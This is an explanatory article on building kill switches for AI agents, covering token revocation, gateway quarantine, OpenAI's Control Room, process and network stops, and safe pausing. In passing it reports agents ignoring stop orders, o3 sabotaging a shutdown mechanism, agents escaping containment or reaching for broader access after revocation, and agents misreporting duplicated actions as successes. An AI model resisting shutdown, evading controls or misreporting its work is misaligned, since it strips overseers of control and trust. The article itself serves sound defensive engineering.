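Operators can revoke an agent's credentials without finding its process. The agent may be running on a supplier's servers or on several machines at once, and it may have started a helper that its operators don't know about. If all the copies and helpers use the same identity, disabling that identity cuts them all off. Revocation also works against a thief who has copied a token. In the Drift theft, shutting down the chatbot would not have stopped the intruders, because they were using its tokens themselves.

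### From the disabled account to the refused call

An agent that uses OAuth normally has two credentials, and a full revocation has to cover both. The agent sends a short-lived access token with each call, often one that expires after an hour. To get a new access token, it presents a longer-lived credential, such as a refresh token if it acts for a user or its own key if it acts as itself.

1. An administrator disables the agent's identity, so the agent can no longer authenticate.
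2. The authorization server refuses to give the agent new tokens.
3. The company invalidates the access tokens that the agent already holds. This is the hardest step, because the systems that accept those tokens may not find out.
4. The gateway refuses every call from the agent, even if its token is still valid elsewhere.

If the company starts with the third step, the agent may replace the tokens it has lost. Microsoft describes how a program immediately asks Entra, Microsoft's identity service, for a new token when a service rejects its old one. The fourth step usually takes effect fastest, so an operator in a hurry should start there and then do the others.

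PolicyLayer, which sells a gateway, stops an agent by replacing its policy with one that allows no tools. The gateway then denies the agent's next call, though it can't take back calls it has already forwarded. MintMCP, another supplier, has a single switch that rejects all of an organisation's gateway traffic, which would stop the other eleven agents as well as the refund agent.

### Tokens that outlive the order to stop

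A self-contained token carries its permissions, its expiry time and a signature from the authorization server. The payment system checks the signature with a public key, reads the permissions and makes its decision without contacting another system. This is quick and keeps working if the authorization server goes down, but it also means that revoking the token at that server has no effect on the payment system.

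Entra uses this kind of token. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a report from the security firm ERNW, explains that when an administrator responds to a suspected attack by disabling a user's account and revoking its refresh tokens, an ordinary access token that the attacker already holds can keep working for up to 90 minutes. Some agent products have the same gap. GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle* calls its "revoke" command a permanent kill switch, but also says that a revoked agent's existing tokens remain valid until they expire.

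The alternative is to check each token's status when an agent uses it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), an internet standard also called RFC 7662, defines how to do this. The payment system sends the token to the authorization server, which returns a record with an "active" field. If the token has expired or an administrator has revoked it, the field is false and the payment system should refuse the call.

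To save time, the payment system may cache the answer and reuse it for a while. Richer warns that a revoked token still works during that window. A shorter cache time narrows the window but causes more traffic, and a system that handles very sensitive data can turn caching off. The load from frequent checks depends on scale. According to Insinuator, Microsoft decided against introspection because an extra round trip for every call would add too much overhead. A refund agent that writes once every five seconds would need only twelve checks a minute, which any payment system should be able to handle.

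A company also needs a way to tell the authorization server that a token is no longer good. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a request for this purpose. The request invalidates the token and, where applicable, others from the same grant of access. It comes from the program that obtained the token, so it suits a harness that cleans up after a finished task better than an emergency in which nobody trusts the agent. It also goes only to the authorization server. The payment system will detect the change if it uses introspection, but not if it checks self-contained tokens by itself.

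### Sending the news to the systems that accept the token

Identity providers can instead notify the receiving systems when something changes. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) is a standard for sending these notifications. In Microsoft's version, called continuous access evaluation, services such as Exchange and SharePoint subscribe to events in Entra. When an administrator disables an account or revokes its refresh tokens, Entra notifies these services, and they reject the account's tokens before they expire.

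Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes while the message spreads. ERNW measured the delay for four services by sending a request every ten seconds until the service refused it. SharePoint and Teams mostly took 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange often took up to five minutes, even after an administrator explicitly revoked the tokens, and Microsoft Graph varied from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. These figures are rough because ERNW took only three measurements for each combination. Restrictions on network location took effect instantly every time, probably because each service keeps its own copy of those rules and doesn't have to wait for a message.

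Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. Of the 740 Microsoft resources for which ERNW obtained readable tokens, only 33 supported the mechanism. Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys, showed no sign of support. Other companies can't add the mechanism to their own software, except indirectly through Microsoft's network security product, so if the refund agent used another supplier's payment system, Entra's message would never reach that system.

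Even where a service supports the mechanism, the program requesting a token chooses whether to use it. Insinuator points out that unless the company has tied a refresh token to a particular device, someone who steals it can request an ordinary access token, which these messages can't revoke.

Microsoft also lets tokens covered by these revocation messages last up to 28 hours, reasoning that expiry matters less if revocation is fast, but this holds only if the message arrives. ERNW found the longer lifetime in only 7 of the 33 resources, and a company can restore the usual 60 to 90 minutes by setting how often users must sign in.

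Agents that act under their own identity get less protection. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the feature for software accounts works only for requests to Microsoft Graph, and developers have to opt in. It excludes managed identities, a common type of account whose credentials Azure manages. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses an August 2026 community post whose title advertises "instant revocation" for software accounts, but access can last much longer. In michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals*, a practitioner deleted an application's account but could still send requests with its token until about 24 hours after the token was issued. This was a single undated test of one application, and Microsoft may have fixed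 the fault since. It is still a good reason for a company to test its kill switch on a harmless agent before relying on it.

In an emergency, the company should disable the whole identity instead of removing one of its roles. Microsoft says changes to group membership can take up to a day to reach the services, and Insinuator notes that removing a role isn't on the list of events that trigger a message. If an administrator disables a user's account by mistake and restores it straight away, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise it, and Exchange takes 35 to 40.

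### Okta's manual switch

The identity software company Okta says on its support site that the kill switch in its agent management product is a manual procedure. The administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorization server. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but existing ones work until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them.

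The three parts correspond to stages in how an agent gets access. Okta's *AI agents* describes a process in which a user signs in through the linked application, and the agent authenticates with its own key and exchanges proof of that sign-in for an intermediate token. The agent then exchanges that token for an access token at the authorization server that protects, say, the order database. Deactivating the agent's record should already prevent it from authenticating, while the other two steps block ways to get around the deactivation. However, many agents may use the resource that an authorization server protects, and if all twelve agents get their tokens from the same server, disabling it would presumably cut off all twelve.

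Deactivating an agent also leaves its key in place, according to Okta's help pages, so a company that suspects the key was stolen should replace it before reactivating the agent. The administrator has to add the new key before deactivating the old one, because Okta won't deactivate an agent's only key.

Unusual behaviour doesn't trigger the switch, though Okta lists automatic triggers as a future feature. For now, it advises customers who need a fast response to set up their own monitoring alerts and written instructions for staff. But in a press release, Okta claims that its Universal Logout for AI Agents "can instantly revoke all access tokens" when an agent strays from its task. The support page is better evidence of what an administrator can expect, because it describes the procedure and its gaps.

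### MuleSoft's switch at the gateway

MuleSoft, a Salesforce company whose software connects business systems, puts its kill switch at the gateway. When it announced the switch's general release, MuleSoft wrote that an operator can stop a single request, a session, an agent instance or a whole tenant (one customer organisation's part of the platform). For the refund agent, these might be one £60 refund, one customer's ticket, the agent itself, or everything the company runs there. MuleSoft complains that on other platforms, operators often have to shut down the software that all the agents run on.

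*Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, MuleSoft's product documentation, explains how to quarantine an agent, but not how to stop a single request, session or tenant. One policy monitors an agent's traffic for signs such as leaked personal data or prompt injection. When the policy flags an agent, a person reviews the history and decides whether to quarantine the agent. If they do, a second policy blocks it by the identity in its verified token, so other agents can keep running if each has its own identity. A person can restore access later, and the platform logs both the quarantine and the restoration.

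The block applies at "model proxies", the checkpoints between agents and the models they use. An administrator has to add the policy to each proxy separately, and any proxy without it would still serve a quarantined agent. The feature works only on gateways that customers manage themselves.

Blocking an agent's access to its model doesn't necessarily cancel its access to the payment system. MuleSoft claimed in an earlier announcement that the switch also revokes the agent's tokens and blocks its credentials, but the quarantine instructions describe only the block at the proxies. Until a company has confirmed in a test that the switch does both, it should also disable the agent's identity. Otherwise, anyone with a copy of the payment token might be able to keep using it.

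### How many writes get through

The time from an agent's first wrong action to its last has four parts:

$$T = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{propagate}} + t_{\text{cached}}$$

The total time T before an agent is stopped has four parts. The first is the time until a person or system notices the problem, and the second is the time from then until somebody orders a stop. The third, propagation, is the time the order takes to reach the system that enforces it. The fourth is how long any permission keeps working after that, for example through a self-contained token or a cached response saying a credential is still active. Dividing T by the time between writes gives roughly the number of wrong writes.

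If the refund agent makes one write every five seconds and renewed its one-hour token just before the authorization server cut it off, it could make up to 720 more writes (3,600 ÷ 5). If every write were a refund at the £100 cap, the company would lose £72,000 after disabling the agent. On average, the token would have half an hour left, enough for 360 writes. If the payment system instead checked each token with the authorization server and cached the result for five seconds, about one more write would get through.

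The table applies the same rate to the delays described above. It shows what would happen if the payment system behaved like each of these services.

| Source of the delay | Delay | Wrong writes |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answer with a five-second cache | 5 seconds | About 1 |
| Most revocations in SharePoint and Teams | 10–40 seconds | 2–8 |
| Slow revocations in Exchange | 5 minutes | 60 |
| Longest delay in Microsoft's documentation | 15 minutes | 180 |
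| One-hour token that nobody can revoke | Up to 1 hour | Up to 720 |
| 28-hour token, if no message arrives | Up to 28 hours | Up to 20,160 |

These figures exclude the time it takes to notice the problem and decide to stop the agent. Suppose an employee notices the bad refunds after ten minutes, a manager takes five more to order a stop, and the order takes ten seconds to arrive. The agent has made 182 writes by then, and it can continue until its cached permission or token expires. A five-second cache brings the total to 183, while a one-hour token brings it to 902. Replacing the token with the short cache is therefore worthwhile, but shortening the cache further would prevent at most one more write. The company would do better to notice the problem sooner, or to let somebody on duty stop the agent without waiting for a manager.

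Shorter-lived tokens are a simpler remedy when the receiving system can't check a token's status. A five-minute token would limit the extra writes to 60. Microsoft tried reducing token lifetimes and found that this made its services less reliable and more annoying to use without removing the risk. The trade-off may be better for an agent that works through a queue, because no user is affected by the renewals. But the agent would have to renew its token twelve times as often, and it would lose access within five minutes if the authorization server failed.

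### Access that survives revocation

Disabling an agent's identity does not affect a key that belongs to another account. A static API key, for example, works until somebody cancels it in the system that issued it. Surapani and colleagues describe revocation of these keys as manual and irregular. An agent may have copied a key into a file, a log or a message to another agent, and the company can't cancel a key it doesn't know about.

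One remedy is to keep keys away from agents. MuleSoft describes storing the keys in a vault and putting only references to them in the agent's configuration. The platform fetches a key when a call needs it and wipes it from memory when the company revokes access. Replacing the key in the vault updates every proxy that uses it, but the company still has to cancel the old key with its issuer, or any copies will keep working.

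Some software also opens its own session after the first sign-in and doesn't check with the identity provider again until that session ends. Even within Microsoft's products, a user who is editing an Office document with colleagues may keep access until they close it. The problem is worse between companies. Surapani and colleagues consider it an open question how quickly one organisation learns that another has withdrawn an agent's credentials. Okta notes that deleting an agent from Okta doesn't delete it from the application it came from. The company needs a list of every outside system the refund agent uses, with instructions for ending its sessions in each.

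A gateway can refuse only the calls that pass through it. If the refund agent can reach the payment system over the network and has a valid token, it can bypass the gateway. The payment system should therefore accept refund requests only from the gateway. This wouldn't help with agents that employees set up without registering them, which Surapani and colleagues call shadow agents. These often run on an employee's own access or a shared key, so they have no separate identity to disable.

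Shared credentials also limit revocation, since cancelling one stops every agent that uses it. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) announced a partial improvement in August. GitHub's kill switch used to cancel all of a user's credentials at once, but administrators can now cancel one type, such as OAuth app tokens, and leave the rest. If an agent uses an employee's account through an OAuth app, administrators could cut off the agent without cancelling the SSH keys the employee signs in with. Two agents that both use OAuth apps on that account would still lose access together.

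Revoking an agent's credentials can also lead it to look for other ways to get access. To the agent, a revoked token may look much like a technical fault, and both the PocketOS agent and many of the models that Yang and colleagues tested responded to such faults by using broader access. A refund agent whose token is revoked might do the same if it is still running and can access an administrator's key.

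## Stopping an agent by cutting off its model, process or network

An agent may keep running after it loses its credentials, so some security specialists prefer to take away something it can't run without. Every agent needs a model to choose its next step, a machine to run its harness, and a network to connect it to other systems. A company that has lost track of some of the refund agent's keys should at least know which model the agent uses and where it runs.

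The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) included this kind of stop in its interim advice of August 20, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by restricting its network access and its communications with model infrastructure. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* quotes the NCSC as saying that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug". The NCSC also recommends short-lived credentials, so it treats these stops as an addition to revocation.

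### Why typing "stop" isn't enough

Typing a stop order into the chat is the easiest way to try to stop an agent, but the harness usually just adds the order to the model's input, so the run ends only if the model complies. The safety researcher in Yan's paper tried this while an agent was deleting her email, and the agent carried on. Someone could also plant an instruction for the model to ignore such orders, and some harnesses may not pass on a new message until the current step has finished.

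One case doesn't show how often agents ignore an order to stop. But a company mostly needs to stop an agent when the model is already behaving unexpectedly, which is when the company has least reason to expect it to obey. Long tasks add to the risk. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running work, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw failures that its earlier evaluations had missed, so it paused access. Before restoring limited access, it improved the model's training and also added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control.

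The kill switch also has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. Windows Central's *Elon Musk "concerned" by ChatGPT ignoring 7 shutdown commands in a row* covers a 2025 laboratory test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in a few runs. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* describes agents under test getting past the restrictions meant to contain them. The NCSC warns that agents may discover weaknesses in their technical controls and advises organisations to separate the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the model service where possible. A company following this advice would not let the refund agent edit files on the server that hosts the agent's kill switch.

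### OpenAI's Control Room

On November 9, 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that stops a research job from getting any more output from a model. OpenAI built it for its own training experiments, evaluations and data processing, many of which involve agents. Immediately after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had taken the much broader step of pausing its frontier models in research clusters for a whole class of runs, including those that could execute code.

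The design has three parts, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. The first is the job itself. The second is the inference engine, which is a model running on graphics processors and producing output. The third is the Control Room service, which keeps a record of every job. A job may use several engines, and an engine may serve several jobs, so switching off one engine could leave part of a dangerous job running while it interrupted harmless ones. OpenAI avoids this by giving each job an identifier. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the process in detail:

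1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code registers with Control Room and receives an identifier. If the job involves agents, OpenAI requires an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
2. Whenever the job needs model output, its code sends a request and the identifier to an inference engine.
3. Before the engine answers, it asks Control Room whether this job may continue.
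4. If Control Room agrees, the model generates its output and the engine returns it to the job.
5. When a person or a monitoring system decides to stop the job, Control Room receives the order and records that identifier as terminated.
6. The job's code is still running and may request more output. The engine checks the identifier again, Control Room denies permission, and the engine refuses the request. The same happens at every other engine the job tries.

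Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI put the check in the engine software that runs its models. This software has far fewer versions than the research code, and all research requests pass through it, so OpenAI can maintain one check there and apply it to everyone. The check works even when a job's own code is faulty. The company rejected putting it in each job's code because that code is decentralised and changes often, and a researcher could easily break a safety check while fixing something else. The check fails if somebody starts an engine without it, so OpenAI continually scans for engines where it is missing or turned off.

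### What the 35 seconds include

OpenAI says that Control Room stops a job from making further progress at most 35 seconds after receiving the order. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes the company as attributing the delay to a cache of permissions. Without the cache, Control Room would have to answer a query for every request. If a job made 1,000 requests a second, storing a permission for 30 seconds would replace 30,000 queries with one. But as with a cached token check, a job that has been ordered to stop can continue until its stored permission expires. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

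A refund agent that makes one write every five seconds could make about seven more in 35 seconds. That delay is similar to the delay for a revocation in SharePoint or Teams, and far shorter than the life of a one-hour token that nobody can revoke. However, the 35 seconds cover only the last two parts of the delay formula, propagation and cached permission. In OpenAI's short announcement, reproduced in Infostart's *35 másodperc alatt állíthatja le az elszabaduló AI-t az OpenAI új rendszere* (2026), they start at "a decision to intervene". In the longer explanation, they start when Control Room receives the instruction, which is more precise because somebody may take several minutes to send the order after deciding to stop a job.

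An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows how much longer the earlier parts can take. An agent in training exploited a gap in its network restrictions to query an outside chatbot. A monitoring model raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and there was confusion over whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. In that time, the refund agent could have made 1,800 writes. Control Room would fix the automatic stop if the fault was in the link between the monitor and the job, but it can't settle a disagreement about whether to stop. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's announcement doesn't explicitly present Control Room as a response to this incident.

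The figures come from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them. CIOL adds that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often it has used Control Room to stop jobs, or how many of those stops followed false alarms.

### Refusing everything when Control Room fails

Control Room fails closed, meaning that if the service goes down, the engines refuse all requests until it recovers. An attacker therefore can't keep a dangerous job running by disabling Control Room, though cached permissions would presumably let the job continue briefly. When OpenAI announced the system, it already failed closed for all research on frontier models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI planned to extend this to its other research within days.

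The disadvantage is that one fault can stop everything. A laboratory can probably accept this more easily than a shop can. If OpenAI's experiments halt for an hour, researchers lose time and computing power, but if the company with twelve agents loses its authorization service for that long, deliveries and invoices stop along with refunds.

### What a company can copy

Control Room doesn't cover agents that OpenAI's customers build on its models. Raj reports that OpenAI serves those customers through separate, more centralised infrastructure, where the company says it can already take down a model deployment when required. Doing so would presumably stop every agent using that deployment, just as all users lost Fable 5 when Anthropic withdrew it. A customer that wants to stop only one refund agent therefore needs its own switch.

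An organization can build a kill switch by sending all its agents' model requests through a proxy that checks each agent's identity. MuleSoft's quarantine already works this way. Each agent needs a separate identifier, and none should have a key that lets it contact the model's provider directly. The proxy also has to prevent a stopped agent from registering again under a new identifier.

Even if the proxy refuses every request to the model, the harness may still have actions to carry out. If the model's last output contained ten refund requests, the harness may send all ten to the payment system after the model has become unavailable. A script that the agent scheduled earlier can also run without the model, because it already contains the commands. And if the agent's code can reach the open internet, it might get its next instructions from another model. OpenAI's September incident makes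 this last possibility more plausible.

For these reasons, the company should also refuse the agent's tool calls at the gateway. Unlike harsher stops, cutting off the model preserves the harness's memory of the task. If the alert turns out to be false, the proxy can accept requests again and the agent can resume the same ticket.

### CrowdStrike's switch

CrowdStrike, a security company, announced its AI Kill Switch on November 3, 2026, as part of Falcon Guardian, a product that monitors agents inside a business. According to CrowdStrike, an authorized administrator can terminate a running agent, prevent it from restarting on a chosen computer or group of computers, and cut its access to the company's network. The product logs each action. Without the restart block, an employee, a scheduled job or another program might launch the agent again. The block covers only the chosen computers, so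 a copy elsewhere could still start.

The announcement is unclear about where the first of these stops takes place. CrowdStrike writes in one passage that the switch "starts on the endpoint", meaning the laptop or server where the agent runs, and in another that its software stops the agent "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch* takes the second passage to mean that the gateway stop works now and the endpoint stop is planned next. This more cautious reading is probably right, because the second passage comes from the part of the release that explains how the product works.

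Press accounts differ as a result. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* repeats both statements. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* and The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents* leave out the gateway and report that the product is available immediately and lets security teams terminate agents. A reader of either article would reasonably expect the product to end a program on an employee's laptop today.

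The distinction matters most for coding agents, which often run on laptops. A stop at the gateway can block an agent's requests to business systems, and to its model if those requests also pass through the gateway. But a command the agent has already started could keep deleting files on the laptop, because deleting local files does not involve the gateway. A stop on the endpoint could also end the command.

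CrowdStrike is one of several companies offering a kill switch for AI agents. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, overstated the novelty when he said that people building agents "never had the off button, and now they do". Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) had described MuleSoft's switch in September, and TechRadar lists several other rivals. One of them, JetStream Security, offers to disable a single agent without disrupting a company's other AI work. Another, Trust3 AI, can stop an agent automatically when its security score falls below a set level.

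### Ending the process or the container

An operating system can end a process, which is a running program, whatever the program is doing. On Unix systems, an ordinary termination signal lets the program clean up first, but the program can ignore it, just as an agent can ignore a typed message telling it to stop. An emergency stop therefore needs a forced termination signal as a fallback, which ends the process without giving it a chance to respond.

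Ending the harness may leave other programs that it started still running. These are easier to find if the agent runs under its own account on the machine. Schmalbach, a software developer, recommends giving every autonomous run its own Unix identity and a narrow process namespace, which limits the processes it can see. If twelve agents share one account, an administrator who ends everything under that account will stop all of them, and the agents may also be able to stop one another. Schmalbach would therefore withhold the general power to end other accounts' processes. To restart its own job, an agent would send a request to a supervisor program that could restart only that job.

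Many companies run their agents in containers, which package a program with the files it needs and isolate it from other programs on the same machine. Stopping a container normally stops everything inside it. But Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, usually replaces a stopped container to keep services available, so the operator has to set the number of copies to zero.

*Infrastructure Kill Switch*, a guide for operators of AI systems, describes a dedicated control that lets the operator stop the model service by reducing its number of running copies to zero. The control is hosted separately from the main application, so it still works if an attacker has taken over the application or the application has frozen. But because it turns off the model service, all twelve agents would stop if they shared that service. To stop only the refund agent, the company should run that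 agent's harness as a separate service and reduce that service to zero copies instead.

The guide treats this as a backup. Its companion page, *In-Application Stop Button*, describes a gentler control that operators should try first. When somebody presses the button, the system finishes the requests it is already processing and answers new ones with a "service suspended" message. This avoids losing data and leaves fewer tickets half-handled. The button is a good choice for stopping an agent for maintenance or to check a suspicious pattern. However, if the agent is already sending a £100 refund to a fraudster, it will finish sending it.

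### Cutting the network

A network block stops an agent's machine or container from exchanging data with other systems. It is quicker to set up if the company has followed the NCSC's advice to refuse connections by default and allow only those the agent needs. For example, the refund agent might be allowed to connect only to the order database, the payment system and its model. An operator can then isolate it by removing those three entries from the allowlist, without guessing which other addresses it may try. If the model runs on a provider's servers, this also cuts off the model.

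After a network block, the agent's process can still read and change anything on its own machine. The block is therefore less effective against an agent that edits local files than against one that works entirely through remote systems. Operators also need a separate way to reach the isolated machine, or they can't end the process or copy its logs.

Digitalisation World's *Stopping AI agents from running riot* accepts that software is good at spotting unusual behaviour but argues that the last line of enforcement should be physical, because an agent with continuous access to both a company's live data and its backups could end the business. Physical disconnection makes sense for the backups, which don't need a permanent connection, but it is a poor way to stop a single refund agent. The agent probably runs on a cloud supplier's hardware, where the company can't pull out a cable, and disconnecting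 a machine would interrupt everything else on it.

### How the stops compare

The table compares ways to stop an agent that runs on a shared platform. None of them can undo an action that another system has already accepted.

| What the operator cuts | What stops | What may keep running | What the company needs in advance | What else may stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials and tools | Calls that need those credentials | The model, the harness and calls that use other keys | A separate identity and a list of every system that accepts it | Other agents with the same credential |
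| Model access | New decisions by the model | The harness, tool calls it has already received, and scheduled scripts | An identifier on every model request, and no other route to a model | Every agent on the model, if the operator shuts down the whole service |
| Process | The harness | Programs the harness started, and copies on other machines | A separate account on the machine | Other jobs, if the operator ends everything under a shared account |
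| Container | Everything inside the container | Programs the agent started elsewhere | A separate container, and a control the agent can't change | Other agents in the same container |
| Network | New traffic to and from the agent | Work on local files | A separate network identity and a short list of allowed connections | Other programs behind the same connection |
| Whole machine | Every program on the machine | Copies and scheduled jobs elsewhere | Physical access or a separate management system | Everything else on the machine |

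The rows for the model and the network suggest an order for stopping the refund agent. An operator should first block its traffic so that queued refunds can't leave the harness, and also refuse its model requests if they travel by another route. The process can keep running for a few minutes while somebody saves its logs and its record of the current ticket. The operator can then end the process and set the number of copies to zero. The order should be reversed for a coding agent that is deleting local files, because it may delete more files while its process is running.

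The company should still revoke the agent's credentials, in case somebody has copied them. If the operator restarts the agent with the same token, the company won't be able to tell the agent's calls from a thief's.

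## Keeping the rest of the platform running when one agent is paused

All the stops described so far can interrupt healthy agents that share whatever the operator cuts off. Suppliers such as MuleSoft and JetStream Security claim to have solved this problem. JetStream bases its claim on each agent having its own entitlements, according to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*.

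A stop can easily be both too broad and too slow. Waxell, another supplier, gives an illustrative case in *AI Agent Kill Switch* (2026). A support agent gets stuck in a loop and sends one customer 89 identical emails before a manager notices. An engineer revokes the agent's API key, which also cuts off two healthy sessions, and the customer still receives another 15 emails from work already in progress.

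Arthur's *The Kill Switch* (2026) describes a harder case. A support agent is issuing wrong refunds, and the company has to stop it within five minutes without taking down a payments sub-agent that three other workflows depend on. Separate keys would help with Waxell's problem but wouldn't fully solve this one, because the other workflows need the sub-agent to keep running.

### What each agent needs of its own

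A company can stop one agent without disrupting the others only if it has separated them beforehand. For each part that agents might share, the table shows what happens when the company with twelve agents has to stop its refund agent.

| Shared part | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Identity | The gateway can't tell the refund agent's calls from the others, so it has to refuse all twelve agents or none |
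| Credentials | Revoking the refund agent's key also stops deliveries and invoices |
| Queue | If the operator closes the queue, all work stops. If it stays open, unhandled refunds can hold up the jobs behind them |
| State | The refund agent may leave a shared file half-written, and restoring an earlier copy would erase the other agents' later changes |
| Budget | A refund agent in a loop can spend everyone's allowance for model calls before the operator stops it |
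| Record of actions | Nobody can tell which refunds and emails came from the faulty agent, so employees have to check them all |

Some platforms already separate several of these parts. Cloudflare's *Sub-agents* describes child agents that each have their own database. OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, gives each session its own queue for the sub-agents it starts and by default runs up to eight at a time, as described in *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*. A busy session therefore can't take another session's slots. But OpenClaw's sub-agents all share one process, and the platform doesn't cap their total number, so they can still compete for memory and computing power.

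### The precedent in algorithmic trading

Financial firms must already be able to stop part of an automated business. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately "any or all of its unexecuted orders" at any or all of the trading venues it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible for each order because, according to the regulation, orders can't be withdrawn effectively without this information.

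ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, says in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm can use a mixture of switches and procedures instead of one button connected to every system, as long as a single decision leads to the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any subset. In the trading system described in CQG's *Emergency Controls*, for example, an operator can cancel orders by trader, account or algorithm, narrow the selection to buy or sell orders, and then has to confirm the request.

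An agent platform can attach the agent's identity, the run and the ticket number to every tool call. If the payment system stores those labels, an operator can find every refund the agent has requested since two o'clock and cancel the ones still pending. Without the labels, the operator can stop the agent but will struggle to find its unfinished work.

Trading venues provide a second stop outside the firm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to have their own kill function, which they use when, for example, a member cannot delete its orders for technical reasons and asks for help. Similarly, a company could arrange for its payment provider to hold refunds on request, even if the company's own gateway has failed.

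The comparison is limited because a refund may go through in a second and many business tools have no cancel command, whereas an unexecuted order can wait at an exchange, which has a standard way to withdraw it. Regulators consider selective stops feasible enough to require, but the regulations aren't evidence of how often those stops work in practice.

### A refund interrupted halfway

Suppose a customer reports a dent in a £60 toaster, and the refund agent decides to pay back £20. The harness sends the order to the payment system. One second later, an operator triggers a hard stop, which ends the harness. The payment system pays the £20 a second after that, but the harness is no longer running to update the ticket.

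The ticket still looks unhandled, so an employee or a restarted agent may pay another £20. The second payment would be within the £100 cap, and the total would still be below the price of the toaster. As Gulf News advises for a similar case, the business has to find out whether the first payment is pending, has completed or can still be stopped.

It seems natural to check the payment system first and pay only if no refund appears there. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well agents do this in 25,930 runs with nine models, using a simulation of six services, including billing and email. The experiment didn't involve kill switches, but an agent whose request times out faces the same uncertainty as a company that has interrupted an agent.

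The strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs when the first request had finished and only the confirmation was missing, but in 56% when the request was still on its way. Agents reported success in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated something, so their reports are little help in finding the mistake.

Better models can't fully solve this. Suppose a request times out without taking effect, and the agent would respond by checking and trying again, finishing within time T. Now suppose the original request was only delayed by δ, and λ is the time before a completed payment appears in the records. Li proves that the agent will always duplicate the action if

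$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

because until it retries, everything it sees is the same in both cases. If the agent retries within two minutes and payments take thirty seconds to appear, any original payment delayed by more than two and a half minutes will go through twice. Waiting longer before the retry is a complete solution only if the payment system guarantees a maximum delay.

A better solution is an idempotency key, a unique label for one intended action. The harness could label the payment "ticket 4821, refund 1" and save the label before sending the request. If the payment system receives that label again, it returns the original result without making another payment. When Li changed the simulation so that every action accepted a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because agents left the key off the first request or changed it when they retried,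 so the harness should attach the key instead of the agent. The company should store the key where stopping the agent won't erase it.

Keys can also expire. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that an expired key doesn't justify a retry. If the payment system stores keys for 24 hours and the agent stays paused over a weekend, the system may process a Monday retry of Friday's refund as a new refund.

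### Waiting for a safe point

The operator could have avoided the half-finished refund by waiting to pause the agent until a safe point, when no action is in progress and the company's records are consistent. The refund agent reaches a safe point after it updates one ticket and before it starts the next.

Software often uses a simpler rule. Redis Field Engineering's *tt kill* describes a command that lets an agent finish its current run, then stops it at the start of the next round. This is safe if a run covers the whole ticket. But if each tool call is a separate round, the agent could stop after the payment but before the ticket update, which is unsafe. The company has to define the safe stopping point by what the work requires, since the harness can't determine it from the order of the calls.

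Designers also have to decide how often a harness checks for a stop order. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) compares checking once per step with checking before every tool call and model request. Checking once per step adds little overhead but can let a tool call run after the stop order. In the paper's tests, the stop prevented new tool calls, withdrew open approval requests and ended the agent's helpers. However, one stop test failed once in ten grouped runs, and nobody found the cause. An operator should therefore confirm that an agent has stopped, even if the harness has accepted the order.

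Khan found that the pause functions in several frameworks let other actions go ahead. Khan sets out four conditions for a reliable stop: no controlled action takes effect while a decision is pending, a rejected action never takes effect, resuming doesn't repeat a completed action, and nothing further takes effect after the caller sees that a run has been cancelled or timed out.

Khan also built a gate outside the agent frameworks that enforces these conditions. It blocked every violation found in the tests on all six frameworks and added about a millisecond per write. In a customer-service benchmark, it didn't block any legitimate writes. Like any gateway, it can't stop actions that bypass it or payments it has already passed on.

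### Choosing between a pause and a hard stop

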